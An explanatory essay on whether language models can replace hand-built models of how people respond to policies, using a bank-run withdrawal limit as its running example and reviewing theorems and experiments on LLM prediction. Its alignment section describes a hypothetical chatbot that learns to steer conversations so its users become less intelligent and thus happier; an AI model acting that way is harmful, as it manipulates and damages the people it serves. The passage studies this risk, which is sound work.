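# Whether general-purpose AI models make explicit models of social response obsolete

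## What are social-response models, and what would make them obsolete?

A social-response model is anything that predicts how people and institutions will respond to an intervention, which is a deliberate change such as a law, a price, a message or a public announcement. Finance ministries use these models to forecast how much revenue a tax will raise once taxpayers have adjusted to it, and health agencies use them to forecast how far people will comply with a lockdown. Experts have traditionally built these models by hand, choosing the variables, writing down which ones affect which, and estimating the numbers from data.

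A user can instead ask a large language model, trained on enormous quantities of human writing, what people would do. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, argue that language models have absorbed "implicit models of human reasoning, preferences, and decision making" from that text, and propose using them in place of hand-written rules. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is the claim that general methods which use growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge. If it holds for human societies, hand-built models of social response may become obsolete.

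An explicit structured model is a social-response model whose variables, causal links and parameters someone has written down, so that a reader can inspect each one. A general-purpose model is a large model, such as a language model, that developers train on broad human data rather than for one prediction task. Its implicit model is the knowledge of social response in its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), which is visible only through its outputs. A plain statistical forecast that extends past totals is neither, because it has no broad training and includes few causes.

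Both explicit and implicit models have to predict treatment effects. A treatment effect is the difference between the outcome with an intervention and the outcome without it. If Y(1) is the share of deposits that leaves a bank after an announcement, and Y(0) is the share that would have left without it, the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both for the same bank on the same day, so researchers compare groups. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, a study of panic withdrawals, uses such a comparison. In March 2025, according to the *Online Appendix for “Bank Run, Interrupted”*, 1,200 people in the United States read an alarming tweet about a run on another bank. They were then randomly assigned to one of eight conditions, which included seeing nothing further, a reassuring email from their own bank, or a headline quoting the chairman of the Federal Reserve. Everyone answered yes or no when asked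 whether they would withdraw. The share who said yes after the email, minus the share who said yes after seeing nothing further, estimates the email's effect on what people say they would do, which may differ from its effect on what they would do with real money.

### The main kinds of explicit model

Structural economic models describe what people want and what constrains them, and derive behaviour from the assumption that people choose the best available option. A modeller of bank deposits might give each household a taste for safety and a cost of moving its account, and estimate both from past choices. Economists call these quantities structural parameters because they assume the quantities stay the same when policy changes. To predict the effect of a new rule, the modeller keeps the tastes and costs, changes the rule, and works out the households' new best choices.

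In an agent-based model, the modeller programs many agents, gives each a rule of behaviour, lets them interact over many rounds and observes the result. The modeller doesn't have to assume that the agents choose well or that the system reaches an equilibrium. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) uses this method to model the American bank failures of March 2023, with 50 depositors at each of three banks. The method suits situations in which one person's action changes what the next person sees. Its drawback is the work of specifying the rules, which Koaik and colleagues describe as a knowledge bottleneck.

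The simplest epidemic models divide a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered, and set the number of new infections per day at βSI/N, where β combines how often people meet with how easily they infect one another. If β is constant, people in the model don't react to the epidemic. Epidemic models with behaviour let β fall as the danger grows, for example as β = β₀/(1 + kD), where D is the recent number of daily deaths and k is the strength of people's caution. In such a model, the population is already partly staying at home when a lockdown begins, so the modeller attributes less of the drop in infections to the lockdown.

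Game-theoretic models deal with cases in which the best choice depends on what others choose. One is the classic account of bank runs that Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. A bank promises cash on demand but holds long-term assets that fetch less if sold in a hurry. Each depositor does best by waiting if the others wait and running if they run. Rajan and Ruaño applied the model to Silicon Valley Bank's balance sheet, assuming that 24 percent of depositors need their money early, and found two self-consistent outcomes, one in which 24 percent withdraw and one in which everybody does. The theory does not determine which will happen. Later models, known as global games, add a little private noise to what each depositor knows, which leaves only one outcome under suitable assumptions. Rajan and Ruaño object that the prediction then depends on details of who knows what, which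 are hard to measure in a real panic.

A causal graph is simpler than any of these. It consists of variables joined by arrows, each representing a direct influence, and it need not include a theory of why people act as they do. Its main use is to separate what an intervention causes from what merely accompanies it. For example, regulators limit withdrawals when a run is under way, so historical records will show limits and heavy outflows together even if the limits helped. In the graph, the run has one arrow to the limit and another to the outflow. To represent a deliberate intervention, the analyst deletes every arrow pointing into the limit, sets the limit to a chosen value, and computes the effects.

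### A regulator and a withdrawal limit

Suppose rumours of losses spread about a mid-sized bank on a Friday evening. A banking regulator asks an AI system whether to announce, before Monday, a daily limit on each depositor's withdrawals. The limit would directly keep cash in the bank, but depositors may take the announcement as a sign that the regulator knows something bad, and customers of other banks may rush to withdraw before they face a limit too. The regulator would have little time to correct a mistake. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, lost over $40 billion in deposits on 9 March 2023 and closed the next day, as Rajan and Ruaño recount from the Federal Reserve's review.

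An explicit model of the case would list types of depositor, their beliefs and a rule for withdrawing. Rajan and Ruaño's simulation gives a fair idea of the detail. They label each depositor insured or uninsured (93 percent are uninsured at their version of Silicon Valley Bank), assign a low, medium or high tolerance for risk, and draw at random the weight that the depositor puts on the bank's accounts and the weight on social media. They use a language model to make the depositors' decisions, and they also wrote a simpler logistic rule as a check. A rule of that family, with a term for the regulator's announcement, could read:

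$$P(\text{withdraw}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = a + b\,r + c\,s + d\,m + k\,\ell$$

Here r is the bank's apparent risk of failure, s is the share of worried posts in the depositor's feed, m is the share of depositors who withdrew in the last round, and ℓ is 1 if the regulator has announced a limit and 0 if not. The parameters are a, b, c, d and k. In an invented example where z is −2 without the announcement, a depositor has a 12 percent chance of trying to withdraw. If k is 1.5, the announcement raises that chance to 38 percent. If k is negative, the announcement lowers it. The equation does not determine whether k is positive or negative, and past cases may be too few to estimate it well, but a critic of the forecast can see that k is the number to dispute.

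A reader can check the rest of an explicit model in the same way. In Rajan and Ruaño's simulation, the bank's risk index rises by 0.15 times the share of depositors who withdraw in a round and falls by 0.01 times the share who stay. Random shocks aside, the bank's condition therefore worsens whenever more than 6.25 percent withdraw in a round, and a reader can ask whether that is plausible. A reader can also see what the model leaves out. The multi-bank version includes a kind of withdrawal limit, because the bank pays out at most 10 percent of its initial deposits per round. Depositors observe the bank's accounts, the last round's withdrawals and their neighbours' posts, but the paper doesn't list the cap among the things they know. The cap therefore slows the outflow without frightening depositors, so the model leaves out the fear that makes up half of the regulator's question.

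With a language model, the regulator's staff could ask directly what share of deposits will leave by Tuesday, given the bank, the rumour and the announcement. Or they could ask about one depositor at a time and add up the answers, as Rajan and Ruaño do. Their prompt describes a person's tolerance for risk and a deposit above the $250,000 that federal insurance covers. It also includes the bank's figures and recent posts from the person's network, and asks for a decision to withdraw or stay, a short explanation and a social media post. Nobody supplies a value for k, so the answers depend instead on whatever the model has learned about frightened savers. Staff can find out how it treats a limit only by changing the prompt and comparing the answers.

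A hybrid design combines the two approaches, using both specified structure and learned knowledge of social response. Rajan and Ruaño's prompt, for example, also contains "interpretation rules", which state that a depositor is more likely to withdraw if many neighbours are worried or if many people withdrew in the last round. The researchers therefore specified some of the behaviour that emerges from the language model.

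### Why AI alignment has a stake in the matter

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Social-response models are relevant to alignment whenever a system plans, because a system that chooses among actions by their consequences needs to predict how people will react to each one. Its designers can specify those reactions or let the system learn them from records.

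There is a mathematical argument that capable planners will learn such a model anyway. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part. The original theorem assumes that the rules of the environment never change, which is a strong assumption for depositors, who may change how they behave after reading the news. The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. Under its error bound, even an agent that performs perfectly on 51-step goals could misjudge a 1 percent probability by about 2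 percentage points, so its estimate might fall anywhere from zero to about 3 percent.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, gave an early description of what can go wrong when a system learns by acting on people. They imagine a chatbot meant to make its users happy. It learns by trial and error that less intelligent people tend to be happier, and it steers conversations accordingly. They propose keeping this learning inside a simulator and having a person check the resulting policy before release. If the checker finds all of m simulated histories acceptable, a policy that fails with probability above δ had at most an e^(−δm) chance of passing the check. About 300 acceptable histories therefore give 95 percent confidence that the policy fails in no more than 1 percent of cases.

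The guarantee covers only the simulated world, so its value depends on how accurate the simulator is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede in a footnote that a simulator of real driving is far harder to build than one of a video game, that a simulator of human interaction is harder still, and that "the simulator is the ceiling" on what the system can learn. They also admit that a checker can miss harm to anything the simulator does not represent. If the simulator does not track the intelligence of the chatbot's users, nobody will see it decline. Similarly, if the regulator's simulator tracks deposits and cash but not public trust, frequent withdrawal limits could look harmless in every history that the checker reads.

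They distinguish learning from a fixed set of data, which they class as safe in their sense, from learning by acting in the world. This distinction does not separate learned reactions from specified ones. A system that learned about depositors purely from old records and then set off a bank run with bad advice would still count as safe under their definition, because they treat such harm as an unintended side effect that any technology can have. Such side effects are most of the danger when a system advises on social interventions.

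### Four things "obsolete" can mean

People who call explicit models obsolete may mean that these models no longer give the most accurate predictions. Measurement can settle that claim one domain at a time, and the result may well vary. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect AI to do well at routine banking regulation, where decisions repeat and data are plentiful, and badly at protecting the financial system as a whole, where the events that matter are rare and mostly unique. A withdrawal limit imposed during a panic is one of these rare events.

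A weaker predictor can still be a useful part of a stronger one, so the claim that explicit models no longer help as an input to a learned system is a separate one. In *Bank Run, Interrupted*, a language model supplies the effect of each message on people's willingness to withdraw, and an explicit contagion model spreads the withdrawals through a network of 600 depositors with an average of eight neighbours each. Only the value for the message's effect changes between simulations. To show that the explicit model is obsolete in this role, someone would have to remove it and find that the forecasts get no worse.

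An auditor may still need an explicit model as evidence, even if a general-purpose model predicts more accurately. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of models that predict the consequences of actions, concludes that their safety "cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone", since errors in observation, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, rank world models by the assurance they could provide. They place a trained black-box simulator near the bottom of their scale, two levels below causal models that human experts have fully audited. Someone writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, may therefore prefer an explicit model even if it predicts somewhat worse. However, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues doubt that a model of human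 behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. If they are right, the auditor would have to sacrifice one for the other.

Explicit structure can also limit what the system may assume. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible human behaviours, without saying which is likely, and requiring that a plan be safe under all of them. The regulator's designers could accept a recommendation only if the bank would survive every response in a stated range, so the system could not rely on depositors staying calm. Such a range can be useful even if it is useless as a forecast, but a wide one can rule out many options. In Rajan and Ruaño's figures, Silicon Valley Bank held $13.0 billion in liquid assets against $173.1 billion in deposits, so any outflow above 7.5 percent would have forced it to sell long-term assets at a discount. If the designers treat such sales as unacceptable,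 and the range includes all uninsured depositors leaving, the system must reject both staying silent and any withdrawal limit that lets out more than 7.5 percent of deposits. Someone has to justify where the range ends, perhaps with the help of a learned model.

Some of the four claims could be true and others false. A language model might forecast the Monday outflow better than any hand-built simulation, yet the regulator might still refuse to act on its advice without a written model that an outside examiner can check. Or an explicit model might remain the better forecaster of panics, but with parameters based on so few past cases that no auditor would accept them as evidence.

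## Why might a general-purpose model learn social responses without built-in structure?

The case for obsolescence begins with the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the long run, "by a large margin". He argues that building human knowledge into a program helps at first, because researchers are limited to the computers available during a project. Computation then becomes far cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-built ones. He names two such methods: search, which examines many possible moves before choosing one, and learning, which adjusts a program to fit data or experience.

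His examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that also learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, entries that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks later did better with little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same pattern detector across the whole image.

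The argument holds only if the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. If the cost stopped falling, a hand-built method could keep its lead.

Sutton also lists things that researchers should stop building in, including space, objects, symmetries and "multiple agents". He thinks their complexity is endless, so researchers should build in only the methods that can discover it. Agent-based simulations of depositors and the Diamond–Dybvig theory of bank runs are both simple, hand-written accounts of multiple agents. Sutton doesn't discuss social-response models, so applying his lesson to them is an inference, though his mention of "multiple agents" makes it a natural one.

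### From predicting text to predicting people

A general-purpose model can learn how societies react from text, because people have written at length about how they and others responded to laws, prices, threats and rumours. Developers train a language model mainly by having it predict the next word, or part of a word, in a passage. If a passage describes a bank limiting withdrawals and then what its customers did, a model that has learned how frightened savers behave will predict the second part better than one that has learned only grammar.

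Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, conclude that language models are "implicit computational models of humans". They describe social knowledge entering the model through both published social science, which states findings and theories outright, and ordinary writing that shows behaviour without analysing it. Their examples include a verse from the Book of Proverbs in which a buyer disparages the goods, then leaves and boasts about the purchase. A model can learn from it that people bluff when they bargain, without reading any bargaining theory.

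The training objective also rewards correct probabilities. Suppose that in passages of a certain kind the depositor withdraws with probability p, and the model assigns this outcome the probability q. Its average penalty, known as log loss, is

$$L(q) = -p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The penalty is smallest when q equals p. If p is 30 percent, a model that predicts 30 percent has an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50 percent and 0.76 for a prediction of 10 percent. Training therefore pushes the model to predict the right frequency, not just the most common outcome.

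However, p is a frequency in the text. Reporters write about the depositors who queue outside a bank, and seldom about those who stay at home. Horton and his co-authors accept that the record is unrepresentative, because peer review, people's choices about what to post, and developers' selection of training data all filter it. Even accurate text has the same flaw as historical records of withdrawal limits, which mix the effect of a limit with the effect of the run that prompted it. A defender of the argument can answer that text also includes reports of experiments and people's explanations of why they acted, and that a model might learn from these to tell the two effects apart.

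In one simulation, Horton and colleagues tested the effect of a minimum wage by asking 43 language models to hire one of two dishwashers. The candidate without experience always requested $13 an hour, and the candidate with a year's experience requested between $12 and $17. A minimum wage of $15 raised any lower request to that level. On average, it increased the experience of the worker hired by about one month, or about three months if the prompt mentioned a typical wage. The direction matches a field experiment in which Horton randomly assigned minimum wages to employers in an online labour market. Nobody had programmed a rule for substituting experienced workers. Still, this was an easy test, because when the minimum brings both requests to $15, experience costs nothing extra, and any employer who values it will choose the experienced candidate. The size of the effect also depended heavily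 on whether the prompt mentioned a typical wage.

The stronger part of Horton and his co-authors' case is that language models are flexible. They contrast these models with a standard formula for how a person divides money between two players, which weights each player's payoff by parameters estimated from experiments. If the researcher learns that the players are friends, the formula can't account for that, and it can't be applied to three players at all. With a language model, the researcher can describe either change by adding a sentence to the prompt. The regulator's staff could also add that the bank's chairman resigned on Friday, without defining a new variable or estimating its effect. Adding a fact to the prompt doesn't guarantee a good answer, however, and Horton and his co-authors recommend including economic theory in prompts to make simulations more reliable, which is a form of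 built-in structure. They also disclose a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts their simulations.

### What the theorems prove

Learning about social responses can help a model predict text, but training it to predict text doesn't guarantee that it will learn about them. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind, including the earlier one about multi-step goals, come closer to a guarantee.

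Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that must make good decisions after its environment has changed. They represent the environment as a causal graph with probabilities attached, and a change as an intervention on one or more of its variables. They measure the agent by its regret, which is the expected payoff of the best possible decision minus that of the agent's decision. If the agent has zero regret under every such change and every random mixture of changes, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the graph and its probabilities for everything that affects the payoff, except in finely tuned cases. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

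The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In an invented example, an adviser decides whether a bank should hold extra cash, which costs 1 unit and saves 4 units if there is a run. The adviser should recommend holding the cash whenever the chance of a run exceeds 25 percent. An observer describes a situation in which some outside event forces a run with probability q, and otherwise a rumour spreads. If a is the chance that the rumour causes a run, the total chance of a run is q + (1 − q)a. An adviser who switches at q = 1/16 must be treating a as 20 percent, because that value brings the total to 25 percent. The observer repeats the exercise with the rumour suppressed and finds that the adviser switches at about 22 percent, which implies a 4 percent chance of a run without the rumour. The observer can therefore calculate the rumour's treatment effect,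 16 percentage points, from the adviser's decisions without asking for it directly.

The theorem requires good decisions under interventions on all the variables in the environment, which is a strong requirement. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. That assumption is reasonable for a private forecast but not for a regulator's announcement. Later work appears to relax it. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, where mediation means that the decision affects the payoff through the environment.

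The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as halting an outflow and then lifting the limit. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the probability that a perfect agent would achieve. The proof offers the agent a goal that it can reach in either of two incompatible ways. Its choice shows which way is more likely to work, and many such choices pin down P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate P̂ satisfies

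$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half, perfect performance on 51-step goals guarantees an error of no more than 10 percentage points. Guaranteeing an error of no more than 1 point requires 5,001-step goals. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if a failed bank never reopens. It doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because Richens and his co-authors prove that such an agent can perform perfectly without having learned anything about these probabilities.

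The theorems support part of the case for obsolescence. A system that handles social interventions well enough needs a model of how people respond, but it can learn that model in training, so nobody has to write it by hand. Neither theorem shows that any particular language model handles social interventions well enough, so citing them as evidence that language models will predict social responses well assumes the point in dispute.

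Richens and Everitt also note that, even with more computation, an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Records in which rumours and withdrawals appear together may be equally consistent with rumours causing withdrawals and with early withdrawals starting the rumours. Telling which is true takes an experiment or a further assumption. An agent that achieves many goals in a fixed environment may not need to know the answer. Richens and his co-authors point out that it can plan perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other.

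The theorems also don't mean that anyone can read the learned model out of a real system. Both papers propose methods for recovering it from behaviour, but the methods were tested on very small problems. Richens and Everitt used simulated environments with two hidden variables, each with two values. The later experiment used 20 states and 5 actions, which gave 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate. By comparison, a bank with 50 depositors, each of whom has either stayed or left, has about a quadrillion states, even without including what the depositors believe.

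Claims that a language model "has a world model" also need care because the term has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use it for video generators, learned simulators and several other things, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a world model. Richens and his co-authors use a demanding definition, an estimate with bounded error for every transition, so evidence for a looser kind of world model does not establish that a language model has one in their sense.

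### Objections to the argument

Sutton doubts that language models are the kind of method his essay recommends. In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, he called them "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He said they learn from what people wrote, not from acting and observing the consequences, so they "have the ability to predict what a person would say" but not what will happen. He added that a language model doesn't adjust when events differ from what it predicted.

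The distinction between what people say and what happens is clearer in physics than in social prediction. What a depositor would say about a withdrawal limit is at least some evidence of what the depositor will do, whereas what people say about a falling rock has no effect on the rock. Still, people who say they would withdraw may not do it. Patel offered a different reply, that developers could start with a model that imitates human text and then train it on experience. He cited models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics involves working out consequences, while facts about the world have to be learned from the world. He added that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it.

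Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to outperform language models, which he would regard as another instance of the bitter lesson. Explicit models of social response contain even more deliberate human design, so by his reasoning they would be outperformed too. But learning from experience can do serious harm when the environment is a society. For example, a system that learned about withdrawal limits by trying them would have to cause some bank runs.

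The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to the essay within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that successful learning systems had moved human design elsewhere without removing it. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in an image. They also chose the training procedure, assembled the data and encoded what they wanted the system to learn in the labels. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out. Simulations of social response involve similar hidden work, because someone has to choose which people to describe and which facts to put in the prompt.

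Sutton already acknowledges convolution in his essay, and a defender can reply that this kind of design assumes much less than a theory of behaviour does. Convolution builds in the assumption that objects can appear anywhere, but the network still has to learn what they look like. The same network design also serves many tasks, whereas a model of bank runs has to be rebuilt for tax evasion. Brooks is right, though, that a comparison of the two approaches should count the labour that goes into both. He also attacked the essay's condition about computation, noting that some computer architects put the doubling time for computation on a single chip at twenty years, up from one. Developers can make up for slower improvement in chips by buying more of them, but that raises the cost, which Brooks also complained about.

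The supply of data is a more serious difficulty for social prediction. Anna Rogers describes the problem in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 essay in ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference. A Go program can generate as many games as it likes and choose which positions to study, but developers of language models depend on texts that people have already written. Rogers argues that model-generated text doesn't solve this, because the model that generates it depends on the same human knowledge. Almost any large sample of language covers common cases well but misses a long tail of rare ones. A nationwide withdrawal limit is one of these rare cases, and no country can impose it repeatedly under controlled conditions to produce more data.

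Large interventions are rare, but small ones are common. Shops change prices every day, and people constantly write about how they reacted to a warning or a broken promise. A model might combine what it has learned from these cases to predict how people would react to a withdrawal limit. Scarce data also hurt explicit models, as with the parameter k in the withdrawal equation. In an explicit model, an expert can replace the missing data with an assumption, but that assumption may be wrong.

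Whether the combination would work is disputed. The company Simile claims to be developing a model that predicts behaviour "in any situation, at any scale". The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Predicting human behaviour*, reports a 2026 talk in which the researcher Dokyun Lee rejected claims of this kind. Lee argued that success in situations close to the training data is weak evidence of success in unfamiliar ones, and that nobody can validate a model on a situation for which there are no data. Stafford thinks this applies to any account of behaviour that fits past observations without explaining why people act. According to the Lucas critique, a related argument in economics, a new policy can itself change the patterns a forecast relies on. The examples in Sutton's essay can't resolve the disagreement, because the rules of chess stay the same as programs improve.

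### What the argument predicts

If Sutton's pattern carries over to societies, general-purpose models trained with more computation and more data should predict treatment effects more accurately, including the effects of interventions absent from their training data. They should improve without anyone adding a theory of behaviour.

Hand-built structure should also help less each year if, as Sutton claims, built-in knowledge helps in the short term but then reaches a plateau and can even hold back progress. One measure of that help is how much a model's forecast error falls when the structure is added. Suppose a language model's forecasts of deposit outflows are off by 10 percentage points on their own and by 7 with an explicit contagion model attached, a gain of 3 points. If a later language model is off by 5 points on its own and 4.5 with the contagion model, the gain has shrunk to half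 a point, as the bitter lesson predicts. If the later figures are 5 and 2, the language model's own error has halved, but the contagion model still reduces it by 3 points. Rising accuracy alone therefore wouldn't make explicit models obsolete.

The essay gives no timetable, and Go took twenty years longer than chess. Someone who accepts its prediction can therefore explain any current advantage of explicit structure by saying that computation hasn't grown enough yet. Evidence against the prediction would have to be a trend, such as explicit structure providing the same gain over several generations of models while computation kept growing.

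## How well do language models predict the measured effects of interventions?

Researchers can use experiments with known results to test directly what language models have learned about social response. They describe an experiment to a model without giving the results, then compare the model's prediction of the treatment effect with the measured effect.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message, others don't, and everyone answers the same questions. All the original experimenters had publicly recorded their plans in advance, which limited their freedom to report only the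 results they liked.

The team used OpenAI's GPT-4 to simulate the participants. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz, GPT-4 received each experiment's design, the answer scales and profiles of invented people listing their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and worldview. The team then compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict the effects.

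These predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 476 effects and 105,165 participants. It reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none, and a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies. The *Nature* version also reports high correlations for studies whose results GPT-4 could not have memorised, because nobody had published or posted the studies by the date its training data end.

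### Why a high correlation can hide large errors

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that its predictions were about twice the real size.

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is exactly 1, as it is whenever predictions rise in a straight line with the true effects, whatever the slope. But the average error is 2.5 points, the same as if the model had predicted no effect for every message.

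A regulator could use such a model as it is to pick the best of four reassuring emails. To decide whether that email would keep enough deposits in the bank, the regulator needs to know the size of the effect. If the model always exaggerated effects twofold, the regulator could halve every prediction. But someone has to establish that factor by comparing predictions with human data, and it may differ between surveys and bank runs. According to the taz report, human forecasters also overestimated the effects.

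The correlations were lower in a second collection, which covered 606 effects from 15 megastudies. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, usually for their effects on the same outcome. GPT-4 still did about as well as pooled expert forecasters, so the task was hard for people too. It was probably hard partly because interventions designed to change the same outcome often have similar effects, which makes them difficult to rank. It may also have been hard because these studies included field experiments, which measure behaviour in ordinary life.

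Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, evidently because the two made different errors. This counts against a strong claim of obsolescence, since a forecaster that is only as accurate as the language model can still add to its accuracy. But the humans forecast by judgement, so the result doesn't show that an explicit model of behaviour would add as much.

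Ashokkumar, Hewitt and their co-authors also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley points out that a model may still be able to rank existing posts by the harm they would do even if it refuses to write them. Such a ranking can be useful even if the predicted effect sizes are wrong.

### Field experiments

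Survey experiments measure what people say. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) instead tested whether language models could predict the results of experiments in ordinary settings such as workplaces, schools and households. They used Claude 3 Opus to extract the experimental designs and 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024, and to write two false alternatives to each conclusion. For example, if the true conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that they increase it and that there is no relationship. For each conclusion, OpenAI's GPT models then had to pick the true statement from the three, 20 times over.

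The best model, GPT-4o, was right 78 percent of the time. Random guessing among the three statements would be right a third of the time. However, journals seldom publish findings of "no relationship", so a model that never chose that option and guessed between the other two could be right nearly half the time. The test also left out the size of effects. Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from 86 conclusions, so that "increases income by 30%" became "increases income".

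The model chose correctly almost every time for 71 percent of conclusions and almost never for 18 percent. Because it gives the same wrong answer repeatedly, asking it again or checking whether its answers agree doesn't help. If a regulator's staff asked 20 times whether a withdrawal limit would calm depositors and got the same answer each time, they would have learned little about whether the answer was right.

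Chen and colleagues connect the 18 percent of failures to complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their evidence is weak. They regressed accuracy on the topic of each conclusion and on whether its context was positive or negative. Topics alone had no significant effect. Some combinations of topic and context did, but even the best of the six regressions explained only 8 percent of the variation in accuracy, so these factors are of little use for predicting which conclusions will be failures.

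Memorisation is also harder to rule out here than in the survey study. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, and its accuracy was highest on papers published in 2024. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model wasn't reproducing memorised results. But economists commonly circulate their papers for years before journal publication, so drafts containing many of these findings may have been in the training data.

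Effects that depend on circumstances appear to be harder to predict than average effects. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on interviews conducted by language models, summarises a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. The simulations recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, which are cases where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, there is an interaction if a withdrawal limit frightens uninsured depositors more than insured ones.

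### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Developers can try to improve these predictions by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on data for a particular task. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled SocSci210, a data set of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, and fine-tuned a fairly small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on individual responses. In studies absent from the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36 percent better than the original model's and 15 percent better than GPT-4o's. When the model had trained on some conditions of a study and had to predict the others, the improvement was 71 percent.

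Those results support the view that social response can be learned from data, since nobody supplied a theory of the participants. They also suggest that data on closely related interventions are especially valuable. But the measure is how well simulated answers match human answers, which is different from how well a simulation predicts an effect. If a simulation puts both the treated and control groups 15 points too low, it still gets the effect right. A simulation that puts one group 5 points too low and the other 5 points too high is closer to the human answers, but its estimate of the effect is off by 10 points.

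Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated people. They used an experiment in which 59,508 participants in 62 countries received either one of 11 interventions about climate change or no intervention. The interventions included reading about the scientific consensus and writing a letter to future generations. The experimenters measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which was the number of trees (zero to eight) a participant secured by completing a work task. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

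The researchers gave a language model the profile of each real participant, including age, country, education, household appliances and political orientation. For people in the treated groups, they added the text of the intervention. The three models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are small, cheap versions of their developers' models. For comparison, the researchers fitted two kinds of linear regression to the same background information.

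The language models and the regressions were nearly equal on realism. The language models' predictions for individuals were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, compared with 23.0 and 23.7 for the regressions. But the language models' errors on treatment effects were about twice the regressions', at 8.7 to 9.4 points compared with 4.3 to 4.4.

The regressions had a large advantage, though. Li and Ji fitted a separate regression for each condition, using 80 percent of the people in it, so the regressions were fitted to real answers given under every intervention. The language models, with the basic prompt, had no such data. A regression fitted this way can't predict the effect of an untried intervention, and it isn't a causal model of why people act. The comparison therefore shows how far the language models fell short of what was predictable from data on each intervention, but it doesn't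 show that an explicit model would have forecast the interventions better.

Some of the measured error is also chance. The 62 countries averaged about 80 people in each of the 12 conditions. If their answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, sampling alone would shift the measured difference between two groups of that size by nearly 4 points on average. The regressions may therefore have been close to the best achievable score. If so, the language models fell further short than the twofold ratio suggests.

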